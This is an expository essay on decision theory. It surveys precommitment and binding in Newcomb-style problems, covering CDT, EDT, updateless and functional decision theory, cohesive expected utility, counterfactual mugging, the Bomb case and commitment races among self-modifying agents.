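Meacham uses the case to test the Binding Principle, under which a loss does not count against a theory if agents able to bind themselves would avoid it. The principle covers the EDT agent that ends up poor when both boxes are transparent, since with the power to bind itself it could have done so before looking. It does not cover the CDT agent whose predictor acted before the agent was born, because that power would not have helped. Meacham rejects the principle, so he counts each loss against the agent's theory.

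Binding can also be too late for an EDT agent from the start. In a variant Meacham considers, the agent's first beliefs include what the opaque box holds. Binding would give it no new evidence about the contents, so it takes both boxes. Meacham does not think this is as bad for EDT as the earlier case is for CDT, because this agent never expected to get rich by taking one box and so does not knowingly pass up a gain.

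### The successor a CDT agent would write

Rewriting its own code is the most thorough way for an agent to bind itself, but the timing matters just as much. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) illustrates this with a Prisoner's Dilemma between a program and an exact copy of it. Someone writing the program before it is copied should make it cooperate, because the copy will then cooperate too. But someone who can change only the original after it has been copied should make it defect, because the change won't affect the copy.

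Decision theorists call the program that a CDT agent would write to replace itself *Son of CDT*. According to *Son of CDT*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, this successor takes one box if the predictor examined the successor, but both boxes if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out what successor it would write. The successor takes into account any dependence between its choice and the prediction that arises from the rewrite, and ignores any that existed before. Any program that the successor writes will make the same distinction, based on the time of the original rewrite.

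The date of the prediction is therefore less important than the date of the information behind it. Suppose a predictor scans the agent at seven o'clock, the agent rewrites itself at eight, and the predictor uses the scan to fill the boxes at nine. The rewritten agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If the predictor had scanned it again at half past eight, it would have taken one box and gotten $1 million. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* suggests that a look at someone's brain a few hours earlier could be enough to predict their choice, because people seem to hold firm views about what they would do in Newcomb's Problem.

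Soares and Fallenstein show how much a late rewrite can cost. A researcher who can perfectly predict a program from its source code obtains the code of an agent that trades shares. He has a computer virus that would crash the market and cost both of them at least $150 million. The agent can stop it only by paying him $100 million. He will release the virus only if he is quite sure the agent will pay.

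Once the virus is out, a CDT agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this, so he releases the virus. He would not have released it if the agent had rewritten itself to refuse before he obtained its code.

In a variant called Retro Blackmail, the agent gets its chance to rewrite itself after the researcher has taken its code but before he decides whether to release the virus. The agent reasons that rewriting itself now cannot change what he reads in the old code, so a successor that refused to pay would only lose an extra $50 million if he released the virus. It therefore writes a successor that pays. The researcher predicts this too, and releases the virus.

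A CDT agent would write such a successor because it does not believe that its rewrite can change what is in a box whose contents depend on an old scan. It expects any successor to find the same contents, and one that takes a single box to leave $1,000 behind. Some people object that the agent wants whatever successor will earn the most, and that one which always takes a single box will find more millions, even when the predictor used an old scan. This objection works if creating a successor makes the predictor look again, but the prediction then depends on the rewrite, and in that case Arbital's description also has the successor take one box.

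A better objection is that the right successor depends on the problems the agent expects. If it expects someone to pay a large sum to programs that always choose the first option in alphabetical order, it will write a program that chooses that way. If it expects one Newcomb's Problem and no similar problems, one extra line of code is enough. Arbital's description therefore fits an agent that expects others to reward or punish its successor only for what they predict it will do. The description is also informal and has no proof.

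### Choices nobody foresaw

A person who first hears of Newcomb's Problem when the boxes are already in front of her could not have planned for it, but she could have bound herself more generally beforehand. According to Schwarz, the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn endorses the suggestion that people should make themselves disposed to take one box in any Newcomb's Problem, even if they do not know whether they will ever face one.

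The argument for adopting a disposition to one-box is that it makes a difference only in Newcomb's Problems, where people who have it are very likely to do better. Schwarz replies that it can make a difference elsewhere too. In a problem he calls Newcomb's Revenge, the boxes look the same, but a demon has tried to find out what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's Problem. The demon has put $1 million in the opaque box if the agent would take both boxes there, and nothing if it would take only one.

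Everyone should take both boxes in Newcomb's Revenge. People disposed to take one box in the original problem then get $1,000, and people disposed to take both get $1,001,000. A reader asked Schwarz whether an agent could bind itself to take one box in the original problem and two in the revenge version. It could, but this would not help, because the demon penalises it for committing to take one box in the original problem.

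Whether general binding pays therefore depends on how likely each problem is. Let n be the chance of facing a Newcomb's Problem in which the prediction is still to come, and r the chance of facing Newcomb's Revenge. If both predictors are perfect, the disposition gains $999,000 in the first problem and loses $1 million in the second. It pays if

999,000n > 1,000,000r,

so Newcomb's Problem must be at least 0.1 per cent more likely than its revenge. In practice, the agent should bind itself if it thinks the original problem is the likelier of the two. Schwarz considers them equally far-fetched and sees no way to tell which an agent is more likely to meet.

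Newcomb's Problems in which the predictor has already made its prediction matter much less. The disposition to one-box costs the agent $1,000 in each of these, so the gain from a single problem in which the prediction is still to come would cover the losses from 999 of them. A CDT agent would still prefer a commitment that exempts the problems in which the prediction has already been made.

A reader of Schwarz's post replied that situations like Newcomb's Problem are more common than ones like Newcomb's Revenge. People often offer someone trust or power based on their judgment of that person's character, and the person benefits from being trustworthy. The reader thought only someone malicious would set up Newcomb's Revenge. Schwarz answered that the everyday cases may not be true Newcomb's Problems, because real people also care about others, their own integrity and their reputation.

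The reader's reply is more convincing as a case for becoming trustworthy than for taking one box. Employers like Frank's, who look for honest people to fill positions of trust, are common, but people sometimes reward dishonesty too. Suppose partners in the trust game judge character perfectly, so that a trustworthy agent earns 10 and an untrustworthy one earns nothing, while a smuggling ring pays 20 to anyone it judges willing to cheat a partner. An agent should then expect to earn more by being trustworthy only if it expects to meet more than two such partners for every offer from smugglers.

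Some defenders of one-boxing dismiss Newcomb's Revenge as unfair. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares claim that, as far as they know, their theory is reflectively stable "in fair problems", meaning that an agent that follows it would not want to rewrite itself to follow another. Schwarz sees no difference in fairness, because each predictor rewards people for a disposition it believes they have. But Newcomb's predictor considers what the agent will do in the problem it actually faces, whereas the demon considers what it would do in a different problem. That may matter for judging theories of rational choice, but someone deciding which disposition to acquire has to count the losses from both.

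### Have people been predicted well enough for this to matter?

Binding in advance leaves one gap. A CDT agent has no reason to honour a commitment when others predicted its behaviour from information they gathered before it bound itself. A common defence is that this hardly matters for people, since nobody has predicted them in enough detail. To exploit the gap, an earlier predictor would have had to foresee whether a person would adopt a commitment that exempts old predictions or one that does not. The two commitments lead to the same behaviour in almost all other cases, so it would be hard to tell in advance which one the person would choose.

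Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Economists* gives some support to this defence by pointing out that people can only guess at how others make decisions, so they cannot cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma as easily as programs that know each other's source code. But an imperfect prediction can still matter. The table shows how often an early prediction must be right for an agent to do better, on average, by honouring its commitment anyway. It assumes that predictors are equally accurate about agents that honour their commitments and agents that do not.

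| Problem | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's Problem | Just over 50 per cent |
| Trust game | About 57 per cent |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 | 75 per cent |

In the pooled experiments on conversation and cooperation, people predicted each other's choices with an accuracy equivalent to about 60 per cent. That would be too low for this Prisoner's Dilemma, barely enough for the trust game and ample for Newcomb's Problem. But the players made their predictions shortly before the game, and someone predicting a person years before she committed herself would probably do worse.

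A high rate of correct predictions can also be misleading. If nine people in ten take both boxes, a predictor who always expects people to take both is right 90 per cent of the time but never fills a box for anyone. An earlier prediction matters only if it depends on what the person will later choose. In Newcomb's Problem, the predictor must be at least 0.1 percentage points more likely to fill the box for someone who will take one box than for someone who will take both.

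Most early predictions about people probably depend very little on later commitments. Suppose a lender judges a woman by her ten-year-old repayment record, and she knows what is in it. She learns nothing more about what the lender saw by deciding now to become reliable. The defence is plausible for ordinary dealings between people, but weaker when the stakes are as lopsided as a million to a thousand, because even a very slight dependence can then undermine it.

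It is much less convincing for software. Anyone who copies a program before it rewrites itself can run the copy to see what the program will become. Soares and Fallenstein also consider an agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and predict its choice correctly 90 per cent of the time. If the programmers cooperate when they expect the agent to cooperate and defect otherwise, the payoffs in the table give the agent an average of 1.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. But if the programmers made their prediction before the agent could rewrite itself, a CDT agent would still write a successor that defects.

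## Should an agent act as it would have bound itself to act?

Once the prediction has been made, a CDT agent has missed its chance to bind itself. It could still act as it would have bound itself to act if it followed a decision rule that required this. The rule would make up for the agent's lack of a way to bind itself, but it would also make the agent choose something it knows is worse for it by then. Whether agents need such a rule depends on whether those that cannot bind themselves do badly because their theory of choice is wrong, or only because they have no way to bind themselves.

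### An apple in infinitely many pieces

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003) blame the agent's loss on the lack of a way to bind itself. In their main example, Satan's Apple, Satan offers Eve infinitely many pieces of an apple, one after another, and she loses her place in Eden if she takes infinitely many. In Meacham's version, the first n pieces are worth 1 − 1/2ⁿ together. Two pieces are worth 0.75 and ten are worth about 0.999, but taking them all leaves her with −9.

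Each piece is worth taking, whatever Eve does about the others, but if she had to decide about all the pieces at once, she would not have to take them all. Taking none is better than the −9 she would get for taking them all, and taking a large finite number is better still. No finite number is best, since one more piece is always an improvement, so she has to pick some large number.

If the offers come one at a time and Eve can bind herself, she is in the same position as if she decided all at once. If she can't, what she should do depends on how she thinks her choices affect one another. If she believes that taking the first piece would cause her to take all the rest, and that refusing it would cause her to refuse them, she should refuse it and end up with 0. But Arntzenius and colleagues hold that if she believes no choice affects any later one, she is rationally required to take every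 piece. Planning to stop after a million doesn't help, because she will have just as good a reason to take the next piece when she gets to it.

To make this easier to accept, Arntzenius and colleagues replace Eve with infinitely many advisers in separate cubicles. Each adviser decides about one piece and cares only about Eve. No adviser can influence the others, so each should accept his piece. Eve then loses Eden even though no adviser has reasoned badly. An adviser who follows EDT might refuse if he thinks the others are so like him that his refusal is evidence of theirs, but Arntzenius and colleagues are causal decision theorists and reject this reasoning.

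They conclude that being able to bind oneself can be extremely useful, but that an agent isn't irrational for lacking this ability. Eve also needs an unusually strong lock. If the lock has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of failing at each piece, it will almost certainly fail infinitely often, and she will lose Eden anyway.

In *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, Bartha, Barker and Hájek connect the puzzle with money pumps, which are series of trades that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Philosophers often treat vulnerability to a money pump as a sign of irrational preferences, but someone could exploit Eve this way even though nothing is obviously wrong with her preferences. If binding and the other proposed solutions fail, her case threatens money-pump arguments in general.

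### Does the missing mechanism excuse the theory?

Meacham turned the conclusion about Eve into the Binding Principle. Under this principle, bad results don't count against a theory of choice if only agents who can't bind themselves suffer them. Without a restriction, the principle would also protect a theory on which agents should maximize expected utility if they can bind themselves and minimize it if they can't. Meacham therefore suggests applying it only to theories whose verdicts depend on the agent's current beliefs, its values and the acts available to it.

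Arntzenius and colleagues confirmed to him that they held this view. He rejects it because an agent that can bind itself has more options and so faces a different decision problem. Eve would be fine in that problem, but this does not improve the theory's verdict in her actual one.

He compares the principle with an older defence of CDT. In Death in Damascus, a man must be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death will wait for him in whichever city it has predicted he will choose. Once he decides on Aleppo, he has reason to think that Death is there and that he would be safer in Damascus. Under CDT, deciding on either city gives him a reason to choose the other.

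Some philosophers replied that the trouble disappears if the man can perform a *mixed act*, letting a random device such as a coin choose for him. But a coin helps only if Death cannot predict how it will land. The man then has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, when before he had almost none. This changes his situation, so it does not defend what CDT implies about the original one. Meacham thinks a binding act does not defend it either.

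Meacham does accept the weaker principle that if no decision rule could avoid a bad result without binding, the result does not count against any particular rule. This would excuse CDT and EDT only if there were no better rule for agents that cannot bind themselves, and he thinks there are several.

Schwarz is somewhat sympathetic to a stronger claim, that ideally rational agents must be able to bind themselves. He has also defended the claim that they must be able to randomize, which Meacham thinks is clearly false. Schwarz attributes the claim about binding to Arntzenius and colleagues, but they say that rational agents should welcome the ability, not that rationality requires it. Even if Schwarz is right about ideal agents, the rest of us still need to know what to do when we can't bind ourselves.

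### "Why ain'cha rich?"

The Binding Principle also affects a well-known argument for EDT. In the original Newcomb's Problem, agents who follow EDT usually leave with $1 million, and agents who follow CDT usually leave with $1,000. Both sides expect this, so defenders of EDT ask, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Defenders of CDT usually answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. Meacham finds this answer unsatisfying because it shows only that CDT is consistent.

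A better answer is that EDT agents end up poor too, so if being poor counts against CDT, it should also count against EDT. When both boxes are transparent, EDT agents take both, as CDT agents do, and usually get $1,000. In the Yankees and Red Sox bets, EDT agents can expect to lose $7 overall, while CDT agents can expect to gain $7.

This answer fails if the Binding Principle is true, because the principle excuses both of the EDT agent's losses but does not excuse a CDT agent's loss when the predictor acted before the agent was born.

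| Case | Theory whose followers do badly | Would the ability to bind prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Satan's Apple | CDT, and EDT if Eve treats her choices as unrelated | Yes |
| Transparent boxes | CDT and EDT | Yes for EDT, but for CDT only before the prediction |
| Yankees and Red Sox bets | EDT | Yes |
| Opaque box, prediction before birth | CDT | No |
| Walking to Damascus or Aleppo | CDT | Yes |

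The last row is a version of Death in Damascus that Meacham takes from Reed Richter. The man stands in the desert, an hour from each city, with five hours until nightfall. If he is still outside then, jackals will eat him. Whenever he takes a few steps towards one city, he becomes convinced that Death is waiting there and turns back. He wanders for four hours, thirsty and tired, before the threat of the jackals forces him to choose. If he could bind himself, he would pick a city and be there in an hour.

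So a principle that causal decision theorists introduced to defend standard decision theory would excuse several of CDT's failures but also revive one of the main arguments against CDT. Without that principle, every row counts against the theory named in it, which is a reason to look for another rule.

### Cohesive expected utility

Meacham constructs a rule by asking what the agent would have bound itself to do. As in his definition of the binding closure, a comprehensive strategy picks one act for every decision problem the agent might face. The *cohesive expected utility* of a strategy S is

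CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where the sum covers every possible world w. The term iu(w) is the value the agent initially places on that world. The term ic(w : S) is how likely the world is, according to the agent's initial beliefs, if the agent follows S. In the evidential version, this is the probability of w given that the agent follows S. In the causal version, it reflects only what following S would bring about. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and performs the act that this strategy assigns to its present problem.

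With transparent boxes, the strategy of taking only the second box when it is full has a far higher expected value than always taking both. An agent that follows the evidential version therefore leaves the $1,000 behind, even though it can see both sums. An agent that follows the causal version does this only if its strategy could have influenced the prediction, so it still takes both boxes if the predictor acted before it was born.

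The agent doesn't need to have foreseen the boxes, made a plan or acquired any willpower, whereas a resolute chooser needs an earlier plan to stick to. The agent can also use what it learns, because a strategy can assign different acts depending on what the agent knows. For example, if the agent sees that the second box is empty, it takes the $1,000.

The lack of a plan matters in Satan's Apple. No finite number of pieces is best, so the rule has to permit any strategy that comes close enough to the maximum. It allows Eve to stop after 20 pieces, but when she reaches the 21st, it also allows her to follow a strategy of taking 21. She could continue this way forever without breaking the rule. A resolute Eve who had decided on 20 would have to stop there.

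The formula's use of initial values causes a different problem. If the initial values are those of Mark, Verbeek's eleven-year-old who finds girls repulsive, the adult Mark would have to act on a distaste he no longer feels. Meacham gives a second version to show that a rule of this kind can depend only on the agent's current beliefs, current values and available acts. This version uses the agent's current values and its best current estimate of its initial beliefs. The adult Mark would no longer have to act on his old distaste, but the rule would no longer protect anyone against temptation. The woman who now prefers $10 today to $11 tomorrow would take the $10, because her current values favour it.

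Meacham considers three candidates for the initial beliefs:

- The agent's actual first beliefs, which he thinks is an arbitrary choice.
- The beliefs the agent ought to have if it had no evidence at all, which philosophers call *ur-priors*. Some think that every rational agent has the same ur-priors, and others think they can differ.
- The initial beliefs of an ideal agent in the same situation, a suggestion he credits to Dennis Whitcomb.

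The beliefs an evidential rule starts from can change what the agent does. If the rule starts from the agent's first beliefs, and these already include what the opaque box holds, the agent takes both boxes. If it starts from ur-priors, which do not include this information, the agent takes only one.

People often asked Meacham why it is reasonable for an agent to act on its initial beliefs when it now knows more. He answers that if "reasonable" just means maximizing expected utility by one's current beliefs, the question already assumes the standard theory. He thinks we should judge the rule by whether its verdicts seem right, and he admits that some do not. For example, an alcoholic likes the atmosphere at her local bar but expects to drink if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so under the rule she should go. The rule ranks strategies by how well things would go if she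 followed them, without accounting for the chance that she won't. She would do better to plan around what she expects to do, as a sophisticated chooser does, or to have an external constraint that keeps her from drinking.

### Updateless and functional decision theory

*Updateless decision theory* also has the agent choose the policy that looked best before it learned its present situation. Its supporters developed it mainly outside academic philosophy, with software agents in mind. Meacham's theory is the most similar academic one, though "updateless" refers to several rules that differ on how a policy relates to other agents' behaviour.

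Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* explains that an agent following *functional decision theory* (FDT), from Yudkowsky and Soares, asks what would happen if FDT recommended an act in its situation, rather than what would happen if it performed the act. Everything that depends on FDT's recommendation may vary, including predictions that someone made long ago. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* compares this with predicting that a calculator will show 76 for 34 + 42. The prediction and the display agree because both depend on the same function, although neither causes the other. The same is true of an agent's choice and a prediction made by working out the agent's procedure before the agent was born, so an FDT agent takes one box where a causal cohesive agent takes two.

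Schwarz points out that the theory lacks the account of this dependence that it needs. Whether a procedure gives a certain output for a certain input is a mathematical fact. To consider a different output, the agent must suppose something mathematically impossible, and in ordinary logic anything follows from an impossibility. If the procedure in fact outputs "one box", supposing that it outputs "two boxes" would imply both that the opaque box is empty and that it is full.

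William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* raises related problems. In one example, Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take two, and the predictor goes only by nationality. Because the predictor has not modelled the agent's reasoning, FDT seems to imply taking both boxes, although the case for taking one looks just as strong. It may also be unclear whether two systems run the same procedure. In another example, a foreign calculator displays a minus sign wherever ours does not. It is doing the same sums as ours if the sign marks positive numbers there, but different ones if the sign means what it means here.

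An evidential cohesive agent avoids these difficulties because it needs only probabilities. It would take one box even if the predictor based its prediction on nationality, as long as the agent initially treated following the strategy as evidence of being Scottish.

### Paying after a lost toss

These rules differ from CDT and EDT in a case called *counterfactual mugging*. A stranger who can predict the agent's behaviour tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100 and gives nothing in return. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $1,000, but only if he predicts that the agent would have paid after heads.

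Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450.

Agents that follow CDT or EDT would therefore bind themselves to pay if they could. If they haven't done so and the coin lands heads, they refuse. An updateless agent pays without having bound itself, and so does an agent that follows the evidential cohesive rule with a prior that gives heads and tails equal weight.

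Parfit's hitchhiker is alive because he was disposed to pay the $1,000. The agent that pays $100 after heads gets nothing for it, because its disposition to pay would have benefited it only if the coin had landed tails, and it already knows the coin landed heads. Someone who thinks the hitchhiker should pay because his disposition saved him could still refuse to pay here.

If the prior probability of heads is h, paying is the better policy when 1,000(1 − h) is greater than 100h, which is true when h is below 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

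The stranger could also use a mathematical fact instead of a coin, such as whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent that has not worked out the digit might think each answer equally likely and value the policy of paying at $450. But an ideal prior assigns probability 1 to every mathematical truth. If the digit is one for which the stranger asks for payment, an agent with that prior refuses, because it never gave weight to the other answer. An agent pays in this version only if its prior is uncertain about some arithmetic and it keeps using that prior after doing the calculation.

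### The bomb in the left-hand box

MacAskill's best-known objection to FDT is a case called Bomb. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in the left box only if it predicted that the agent would take the right one. It left a note saying that it had predicted the agent would take the right box. The predictor's error rate is one in a trillion trillion. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever respond to what it does.

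CDT and EDT agents pay the $100 and live, while an FDT agent takes the left box and burns to death. Before the prediction is made, a policy of taking the right box would cost $100 almost every time, while a policy of taking the left box would be free but carry a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of burning to death. The left box is the better policy for any agent that would accept that chance of death to save $100, which means an agent that counts its death as a loss of less than about $10²⁶.

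MacAskill thinks this violates an obvious requirement he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent certain of each option's outcome should choose the option with the best one. Defenders of FDT reply that an agent disposed to take the left box almost never sees a bomb there. Out of a trillion trillion such agents, about one burns and the rest save $100. They also object to judging the agent only after it has seen the bomb, since the predictor's error rate describes the agent's uncertainty before it sees the bomb.

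Guaranteed Payoffs also applies to the hitchhiker, who knows once he is in the city exactly what paying and not paying will lead to. Not paying leaves him $1,000 better off, so anyone who thinks it is rational for him to pay has already rejected the principle. In Bomb, acting against the principle leads to a horrible death rather than the loss of $1,000. This increases the pressure to say that the hitchhiker's payment, too, is admirable or useful but not rational.

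Schwarz makes the same objection with lower stakes. Suppose someone can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and nobody will ever blackmail him again. Under FDT he should refuse, because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats. Schwarz calls this insane, because the victim has already received the threat and can no longer avoid it. Schwarz concedes that this is not much of an argument against someone who disagrees, since neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

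Defenders of FDT often argue that agents who follow it do better. Schwarz replies that this depends on how we measure success. CDT agents do better if we compare agents facing the same bomb or the same threat. Over whole lives, FDT agents may do better because they face fewer threats, unless someone sets out to punish them, as in Newcomb's Revenge. MacAskill adds that it is unclear whether Yudkowsky and Soares mean to assess acts, agents or decision procedures, which matters because the best procedure need not always select the best act.

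Schwarz also describes a case in which FDT agents have worse lives. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So under FDT he should have children. A CDT agent in his place would remain childless and be happier.

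### A theory of commitment

One proposal for ending this dispute is to stop treating updateless rules as theories of rational choice. Everyone agrees that an agent that can bind itself before a prediction often should. An agent could therefore make a single general commitment now to act in every future case as it would have been good to have bound itself to act. CDT or EDT would explain why making this commitment is rational, and a separate *theory of commitment* would work out what it covers. Disputes about updateless choice would then become disputes about how to specify the commitment.

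On this proposal, the person who burns in Bomb need not claim that the left box is the rational choice at that moment. She takes it because she committed herself long ago and cannot bring herself to betray her earlier self. This is close to Parfit's rational irrationality, in which someone has good reason to acquire a disposition but no good reason to act on it later. This explanation is also easier to believe of a real person than the claim that burning is in her interest.

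However, if the agent has to make the commitment, it does so at a particular time, and the deadline applies again. A CDT agent has no reason to extend its commitment to predictions based on information from before then. The commitment must also be psychologically possible. People sometimes get up early because they decided to the night before, but this is weak evidence that they could make themselves walk into a fire. Finally, judging which commitments it would have been good to make requires choosing a point of view, so a theory of commitment needs a prior as much as cohesive decision theory does.

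### When the prior is wrong

An agent that judges its policies by an early prior can inherit that prior's mistakes. Suppose an agent in Bomb values its life at $10 million. Its prior assigns a probability of one in a million to the predictor being a fraud with an error rate of one in 1,000, and otherwise treats the predictor as almost perfect. The policy of taking the left box then carries a risk of death of about one in a billion, an expected loss of about one cent. The policy saves $100, so the agent adopts it.

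Now the agent sees the bomb. It knows that it would take the left box, and an almost perfect predictor would hardly ever have got this wrong, so by any ordinary standard of evidence the predictor is a fraud. The agent still takes the left box, because it already gave this possibility a weight of one in a million when it chose the policy. If the right weight was above one in 100, the policy was a mistake, and the agent cannot use its later evidence to correct it.

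Martín Soto develops the general difficulty in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. In the discussion below the post, Yudkowsky objected that updateless agents have no need to avoid information, because they react to what they learn as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agreed that such an agent can let its actions depend on what it learns, but argued that it must decide in advance which information to act on. Acting on more information helps the agent respond to its circumstances but can also let others exploit it, and no rule independent of the agent's beliefs determines how to balance the two. Two updateless agents with different priors may therefore choose quite different policies.

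One reader proposed a compromise in which an agent would ignore what it had observed when choosing its policy, but would use everything it could calculate. It would pay after losing a coin toss, but not if the outcome depended on a digit of pi that it had worked out, and it would never do worse by thinking harder. Soto doubted that calculation and observation can be sharply separated, and pointed out that other agents might not follow the same compromise.

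### Can CDT reach the same policies?

A CDT agent can avoid some of these losses without a new decision theory if it has different values. Schwarz considers a Prisoner's Dilemma between a woman and her clone. Each serves one year if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. If the woman cares as much about her clone's sentence as her own, silence is never worse. If the clone stays silent, the woman's silence reduces their total sentence from 10 years to 2. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 years whatever the woman does. Similarly, a victim too proud to pay has little to fear from a blackmailer who knows him. To build a successful agent for a world like ours, Schwarz would choose a CDT agent that cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such problems practically never arise.

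In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett proposes *policy-based causal decision theory*. Like CDT, it evaluates causal effects, but it evaluates those of policies rather than individual acts, so a policy's effects can include predictions and simulations of the agent. The agent must then disregard some of what it has observed, which Barnett argues is a virtue when others need to rely on its assurances.

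Cooper and colleagues keep the agent's values and decision theory but change its beliefs about where it is. A CDT agent that thinks it might be the predictor's simulation can have a causal reason to take one box. They prove that this approach can also work outside Newcomb's Problem. If the behaviour of predictors and look-alikes varies smoothly with the agent's policy, there are beliefs about the agent's location under which CDT permits the policy that looked best in advance.

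In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against her twin Theodora, who wakes twice with no memory of the other occasion and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only she defects, 2 if both defect and 0 if only Theodora defects. At each awakening, Theodora behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times, copying the majority choice with probability 5/6 and doing the opposite otherwise. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p and F is the probability that Theodora cooperates at a given awakening, Dorothea's expected payoff is 2(1 − p) + 3F². This is highest, at about 2.19, when she cooperates roughly 88 per cent of the time, compared with 2.08 if she always defects.

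Under ordinary CDT she always defects, because she cannot influence Theodora. But there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so she might think she has a 6/7 chance of being simulated. Cooperating then has some chance of changing the majority, and if each Dorothea cooperates with 88 per cent probability, the expected benefit exactly balances what she would gain by defecting if she is real. CDT therefore permits the best policy, but it also permits always defecting. If she expects all the simulations to defect, she has no reason to cooperate, because one cooperating simulation would never change the majority.

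Bomb also has two stable answers, because its predictor worked by simulation. Suppose the simulated agent saw the same bomb and note. An agent that expects to take the right box should think it is about as likely to be real as simulated, so it won't risk its life to save $100. An agent that expects to take the left box should be almost certain that it is the simulation, since a real agent with that policy would hardly ever see a bomb. By taking the left box, it causes the predictor to leave the bomb out and saves the real agent $100. Either expectation gives the agent reason to act as it expected, and CDT doesn't specify which expectation to start with. MacAskill's version excludes the second answer because he stipulates that the agent is certain what its act will lead to, and an agent that might be a simulation isn't certain of that.

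## What happens when several agents can bind themselves early?

An agent that others will predict or rely on does best to bind itself before they do. If several agents bind themselves at once, they can all end up worse off. The standard example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers race towards each other.

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 3 each | 1 for her, 4 for him |
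| She goes straight | 4 for her, 1 for him | 0 each |

If she throws her steering wheel out of the window and he sees it, he can only choose between 1 and 0. He swerves, and she gets 4. The agent's commitment in the trust game made both sides better off, but here her gain comes at his expense, since he would have had 3 if both had swerved.

He can throw out his wheel too. Suppose each driver must decide without seeing the other's choice, and a driver who keeps the wheel swerves. If he commits with probability p, she gets 4(1 − p) on average by committing and 3(1 − p) + p by keeping her wheel. Committing is better for her when p is below one half. In the symmetric equilibrium, each driver commits half the time, so a quarter of encounters end in a crash and each driver averages 2.

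These drivers commit less often when a crash is worse. If crashing is worth −100 instead of 0, committing is the better choice only when p, the chance that the other driver commits, is below 1 in 102. In equilibrium they crash about once in 10,400 encounters and average a payoff of 2.98. But this assumes that each driver knows how often the other commits. If both wrongly believe that the other almost never does, they both throw out their steering wheels and crash every time.

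### Threats and promises

Schelling treated threats as commitments too. Someone who makes a threat has to carry it out only if it fails, as with Gauthier's farmer, who threatened to let the lane decay. Threats are therefore tempting to anyone who expects the other side to give in, because they expect to lose nothing by making one.

Suppose an extortionist demands 5 from a victim and can do her 20 of damage, losing 2 himself. If he visibly binds himself first to carry out the threat unless she pays, she pays. If she has already visibly bound herself never to pay, he would gain nothing from a threat and could lose 2, so he leaves her alone. Each of them therefore wants to commit first. If both bind themselves before learning what the other has done, he carries out the threat, and he loses 2 and she loses 20.

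The threatener may be unable to see whether a particular victim has bound herself. If a share q of victims have done so, a binding threat earns him 5(1 − q) − 2q on average, which is positive until q reaches 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A victim whose commitment he cannot see is therefore safe only if he believes that more than this share of victims have bound themselves.

### Racing to commit

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that can bind themselves at will and that choose only by expected consequences, ignoring how their options came about. He calls such agents bullies, because they will threaten anyone likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. If one such agent commits before another, it can largely control what the other does.

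A commitment counts as first if the other agent learns of it while still free to choose, whether or not it was made earlier in time. An agent that works out by reasoning what its rival will commit to is in the same position as the driver who sees the other's steering wheel fly out of the window, and if it then chooses its best response, it will give way.

This pressures agents to commit before they have thought much. More thought would lead to a better commitment, but it might also reveal that a rival has already committed. The agents would do better as a group if they first learned about the world and each other, but each one gains by committing sooner.

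Two agents that bind themselves early can end up at war even if both only want to be fair. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves to punish bullies but disagree about what counts as bullying. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the division with the highest product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives both sides the same fraction of the largest gain each could hope for.

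The two rules can disagree. Suppose two farmers are dividing ten hectares, and one can farm at most five. The Nash solution gives them five hectares each. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each farmer two thirds of the most they could farm, which is 3.33 hectares for the small farmer and 6.67 for the large one. If each has committed to fight for the share that favours them, their demands total 11.67 hectares, which is more than the land available, so they fight.

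One objection to worrying about commitment races is that serious threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. Kokotajlo answers that people find it hard to make devastating commitments, whereas software can make them by changing its code. He gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, which would have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to it. He is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, but he thinks the stakes are high enough to justify much more work on preventing them.

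### Can sensible agents stay out of the race?

Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that commitment races arise only among agents that give in too easily to anyone who seems committed. His alternative is to accept an unfair demand just rarely enough that the other agent gains nothing by making it. If the small farmer thinks five hectares each is fair and the large farmer demands 6.67, the small farmer can agree with a probability slightly below three quarters. The large farmer then expects slightly less than the five hectares he would have got by asking for a fair share.

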